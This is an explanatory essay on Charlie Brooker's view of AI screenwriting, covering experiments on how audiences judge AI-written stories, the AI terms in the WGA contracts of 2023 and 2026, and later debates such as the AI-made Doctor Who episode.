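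Whether Brooker's verdict holds depends largely on what counts as original. If an idea must owe nothing to earlier work, "Joan Is Awful" is not original either, since Brooker thought of it while watching another drama. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an OpenAI model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which makes Brooker's broadest claim, that such systems cannot produce anything new, look weak. But the result does not settle the matter for fiction, where there is no proof to check.

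### Whether audiences care who wrote it

Brooker's other argument would hold even if the writing became excellent. He told Coup De Main that ChatGPT is "not as mad as real people are", so he doubted audiences could ever get very invested in what it produced. He made the same point in Pennington's article about the Beatles, whose personalities and history are part of what people enjoy. On this view, messy people will keep their jobs because audiences care who made a work.

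Experiments with labels give the argument some support. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) showed 556 people pairs of passages and asked which better matched a given style. One passage came from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells a trivial incident on a bus 99 times, and GPT-4 wrote the other. Without labels, people chose GPT-4's version 55.3 per cent of the time. Accurate labels lowered the figure to 47.8 per cent, still nearly half, and swapping the labels raised it to 61.5 per cent.

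*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found that who a story was credited to had no reliable effect on how much people enjoyed it. In the study, 254 people each read one of two very short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, credited to a human writer, to Claude or to nobody. The average ratings were 4.72, 4.52 and 4.37 out of seven, respectively, but the study was too small to detect a slight preference. People thought the story had taken about two and a half hours to write when it was credited to a human, and six minutes when it was credited to Claude. Those who imagined more work also tended to enjoy the story more, which might give audiences a reason to prefer human writers.

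Emotional investment is closer to what Brooker had in mind. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences* (2024) reports that people empathised more with personal stories by other people than with those by ChatGPT, and that the gap widened when they knew who had written each story. But when ChatGPT wrote a new story in response to the participant's own, people empathised with it more than with a human story. When they were told who the author was, they empathised with both about equally.

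None of these experiments involved an author whom the audience already loved, or anything as long as a television episode. Todasco and Cesare's human writer was an invented "J. Taylor", whose life probably interested few people. Brooker's argument is therefore strongest for famous artists and much weaker for the many screenwriters whose names viewers never notice.

Brooker predicted that the output would be "undeniably perfect in five years", which would be mid-2028. In the full GQ interview, *Charlie Brooker on the big Black Mirror season six shake-up* (2023), he was answering a question about AI images as well as ChatGPT, so he may have been thinking partly of pictures.

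The choices trained readers made in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment make the forecast look more plausible for prose than it did in 2023. Plots need more improvement. The models that Russell and colleagues and Thennal D K and Hatzel tested were among the best available in early 2026, but they still produced stories similar to one another's. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may do better.

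## What has happened in television since

Brooker worried less about ChatGPT writing good television than about executives finding a use for its bad ideas. In the Crab-Man example he gave to Chen in June 2023, an executive asks a chatbot for ten superheroes and gets ten derivative ones. The chatbot can't write a usable Crab-Man script, so the executive hires a human writer, "like a handyman for the day", to make the idea "saveable".

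A writer who invents a superhero can negotiate a price for the idea. If an executive already owns the character, say Crab-Man, the writer is only revising someone else's property and can expect a lower fee, even if the script takes just as long to write. Brooker repeated this worry to Coup De Main in October.

Brooker had no objection to writers using the software themselves. "Photoshop hasn't replaced artists; it's been a powerful tool for them," he told Chen, adding that "writing tools should be in the hands of writers". An illustrator who opens Photoshop has usually decided what to draw, whereas the writer of *Crab-Man* comes in after the executive has chosen the idea. A fake photograph of the Pope in a puffer jacket had fooled many people that year, and Brooker also pointed out to The Latch that a human being had to think of it and type it in.

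The comparison has its limits, since a tool can leave artists in charge and still reduce the number who make a living. Brooker seemed to know this. In the same interview, he recalled that when his nine-year-old son said he would fill a sketchbook with drawings, he thought, in ruder words, "good luck" making money from it.

### "Joan Is Awful" and the strikes

Brooker had already written about companies owning more than they should. In "Joan Is Awful", a streaming service called Streamberry uses a computer to turn the day of an ordinary woman, Joan, into a drama starring a digital copy of the actress Salma Hayek. Neither woman can stop it, because Joan accepted the service's terms and conditions and Hayek licensed her likeness. Streamberry plans to make a personalised series for every customer. It doesn't need Brooker's handyman, but here too the company holds the rights.

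The episode began as "a terms and conditions gag", according to NAB Amplify, a broadcasting trade site that summarised Brooker's interview with The Hollywood Reporter. He had not set out to comment on actors, and the crew filmed the episode before ChatGPT came out. But Netflix released it six weeks into the writers' strike, and American actors went on strike a month later. An anonymous member of the actors' union told the trade paper Deadline that actors saw it as "a documentary of the future". The director, Ally Pankiw, expressed support for the writers when she introduced a screening. NAB Amplify also quotes the IndieWire journalist Harrison Richlin, who wrote that the episode "became a touchstone for artists raising alarms" about the industry's investment in AI.

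The Latch reported that Brooker joined the picket line. When Coup De Main asked how he would explain the strikes to someone who hadn't followed them, he recommended watching "Joan Is Awful", then watching it again and giving it five stars.

### What the writers' contract says about AI

The WGA's strike ended in September 2023 with a new Minimum Basic Agreement, the contract that sets minimum pay and other terms for writers at the companies that have signed it. Its AI terms address the *Crab-Man* problem almost directly. Writers Guild of America East's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that AI is not a writer, so nothing it produces can be "literary material", the contract's term for scripts, outlines and other work by writers.

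If a company gives a writer an unpublished AI draft, the contract protects the writer in several ways:

- **Pay:** A writer who starts from an existing screenplay normally gets a rewrite fee, which is lower than the fee for a new one. The AI draft does not count as "assigned material", so the company cannot use it to justify the lower fee.
- **Credit:** A novel is "source material" for the film based on it, and this affects how the screenwriter is credited. An AI draft is not source material.
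- **Later rights:** The writer of an original story can keep certain "separated rights", which may include payments for sequels. The company cannot deny them to a writer because an AI draft came first.

According to the union's summary, a person who rewrites an AI screenplay "would be treated as the first writer". One writer's reasoning, given in LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry*, was that AI output "does not stand on its own" as a book does, so nobody can adapt it in the same sense.

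An executive at one of these companies can still generate *Crab-Man* with a chatbot and own the finished film, but the chatbot's draft won't lower the writer's minimum fee. However, the rule covers only AI text that has not been "previously published or exploited", so a company might get round it by publishing *Crab-Man* as a comic first. The contract also sets only a minimum. Established writers often charge more, and a studio could still offer them less than their usual fee for a job it regards as fixing an existing draft.

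The company must also tell writers when it gives them AI-generated material. Writers may use AI if the company agrees, but the company cannot make them use it. This comes close to Brooker's wish to put the tools in writers' hands, although the company can refuse.

The union won less on training data. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, it had demanded that nobody use its members' work to train AI, but it settled for reserving the right to argue that the agreement or the law already prohibits this. Brooker had complained that ChatGPT "hoovered up" descriptions of his episodes. The 2023 contract gave writers no payment for the use of their scripts to train AI. In December 2024 the union wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Netflix and Disney, asking them to stop what it called the theft of writers' work.

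In April 2026 the Writers Guild of America and the studios reached a surprise four-year deal after about three weeks of talks (Fortune, 2026). It keeps all the 2023 protections and adds one on AI training. According to the guild's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, a company that licenses writers' scripts, or the productions based on them, to train a commercial AI system must notify the union in writing. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment to writers, but the summary mentions no guaranteed payment. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary "fairly light" on AI.

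The 2026 agreement also introduced a higher minimum for "page-one rewrites", in which a writer replaces all or most of an existing screenplay. The first-year minimum is $57,500 for a high-budget film and $31,500 for a low-budget one. The summary does not connect this minimum with AI, and a writer hired to fix an unpublished AI screenplay, such as *Crab-Man*, should already be paid as its first writer.

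It is harder to tell whether studios have tried to hire writers to rework AI drafts, as Brooker feared. The Writers Guild of America East asks members to report any AI material they receive at work. Its page lists many letters, petitions and bills, but no such case. The contract requires companies to tell the writer, but not the public, when material is AI-generated, so such a job could easily go unnoticed.

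Some AI work may also move to places where the contract does not apply. Benjamin Field, who had been pitching programmes in the United States, said in evidence published by the UK Parliament that American studios were "nervous to the point of not doing anything with AI". When he described how he was working with British industry bodies, the Americans told him he could make the programmes in Britain and export them to the US. Field saw this as a "huge export opportunity" for British producers and wanted legislation to make clear that their methods were legal.

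### Jack Thorne's speech

In September 2026 Jack Thorne, who co-created the Netflix drama *Adolescence*, said in a speech for the Writers' Guild of Great Britain, the British screenwriters' union, that he knew of writers who used AI to "cheat", according to Piwoński (2026), in *Twórca hitu Netflix nie ma wątpliwości*. In Brooker's example, an executive imposes the chatbot's work on a writer. Thorne was talking about writers who chose to use AI, so having writers use the tools instead of executives would not satisfy him.

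Thorne also attacked the government, which he said was "staring at AI with eyes wider than Bugs Bunny". The guild's report of the speech, by Woodley (2026), is titled *Writers are facing our moment of enclosure*, which refers to when English landowners fenced off land that villagers had shared. The guild is campaigning to make AI companies disclose their training data, according to its page *Writers and AI*. Without that information, writers would struggle to show that a company had used their work, let alone charge for it.

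### The AI-made *Doctor Who* episode

Later that month, BBC director-general Matt Brittin told a Royal Television Society convention that somebody had sent him a 50-minute AI-generated episode of *Doctor Who* and that it was "pretty good" (Moss, 2026, *BBC director-general reveals he received a "pretty good" AI-generated Doctor Who episode*). Brittin had taken the job earlier in the year, after 18 years at Google. He added that AI was "not going to replace humans". GamesRadar+'s *BBC boss says he's seen an entirely AI-generated episode of Doctor Who* reports that he also said everyone was now a creator and "Not all the creativity is bad."

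Brittin did not say who made the episode. The most likely candidate is *The Curse of Kilmorag*, a 55-minute fan production that had almost 400,000 views when Doctor Who TV covered it in *Doctor Who Fan 'Reboot' Blows Up Online as AI Controversy Intensifies*. According to the video's description, the screenwriter Thomas Vittlowe wrote the script by hand, and production and editing took two months. AI video models generated most of the footage, and the opening briefly recreates the face and voice of David Tennant, a former star of the series. Griffin (2026), in *Doctor Who content creator Babelcolour defends use of AI*, mentions Vittlowe's project and Brittin's remark but does not say that this was the episode Brittin saw.

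If Brittin was praising an episode for which AI made the pictures and a person wrote the story, the praise would be no evidence against Brooker's verdict, because Brooker had asked ChatGPT for the story. If Brittin saw a different episode, a person, a chatbot or both could have written the script.

The remark was still awkward coming from Brittin. The BBC was trying to save £500 million and had invited production companies to compete for the right to make *Doctor Who*. An executive content with "pretty good" has less reason to pay for something better. But Brittin had not commissioned the episode or suggested hiring anyone to improve it.

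Russell T Davies, who had recently left as the series' head writer, called the comments "clumsy", according to C21Media's *Russell T Davies rebukes BBC chief Matt Brittin for 'clumsy' comments*. He was milder on BBC Breakfast on 6 October. Hibbs (2026), in *Russell T Davies responds after BBC director-general claims AI Doctor Who episode*, quotes him as saying that any opinion he gave on AI would "chase me for the rest of my life". But he said that fans were making episodes that were "broadcast quality — almost", and compared them with the episodes he drew when he was young. He also thought that "we're essentially looking at the end of copyright". Davies expected AI to make companies' existing rights much harder to defend, whereas Brooker had imagined companies using it to acquire rights cheaply.

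Stuart Humphryes, a fan film-maker known as Babelcolour, defends his use of AI. He has been working since 2019 on *The Timeless Doctors*, a *Doctor Who* film due out in December 2026. He told Doctor Who TV that he had nearly abandoned it before AI made some otherwise impossible shots possible, and that the film also contains thousands of traditional effects shots. Like Brooker, he compares AI with Photoshop, and says the results "are only ever as good as the craft of the user". The comparison suits Humphryes because he had the idea long before he had the tool, and he controls the film, so no executive can give him a bad outline and pay him less to fix it.

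### What Brooker has said since 2023

Brooker has continued to describe AI writing as frightening. In the Hollywood Reporter interview, from no later than November 2024, he spoke of the "raw animal panic" that takes over when a writer first sees what such systems produce. He had used almost the same phrase in Sydney a year earlier. In April 2025, Interview Magazine asked him about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work, in *Black Mirror Creator Charlie Brooker on Drones, Rabbit Holes, and Broligarchy*. He imagined everyone becoming obsolete "within an afternoon" and wondered whether that might be better than the present.

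He also told the magazine that Netflix had never really given him "a dumb note". Notes are executives' comments on a script, and by the Edinburgh TV Festival later that year he was worried about them. DeArmitt reports in *Black Mirror's Charlie Brooker isn't worried about AI taking writers' jobs* that Brooker passed on a prediction from another, unnamed writer that executives would feed a script into an AI program, watch a rough video of it, and base their notes on the video. Brooker imagined them asking him to lose the bit with the pig, or to explain why everyone had eight fingers, which would be the program's mistake.

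He still saw executives as the main danger. In 2023 he had expected the chatbot to produce an idea and a writer to repair it, but in Edinburgh he described the writer producing the script first, and then "the script becomes a prompt". The WGA's rules on pay and credit would do little about this, since the writer would already be the first writer. The notice required by the 2026 agreement would not obviously apply either, because it concerns licences to train AI, not using a program to preview one script.

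Brooker was not sure any of this would happen. He thought executives might resist because "they love their jobs as well", and he hoped there would still be work for people in "keeping keyboards warm with flesh". But his newer worry doesn't depend on how well AI can write, because an executive could judge a writer's script by a clumsy AI video of it even if the program had never produced an original idea.
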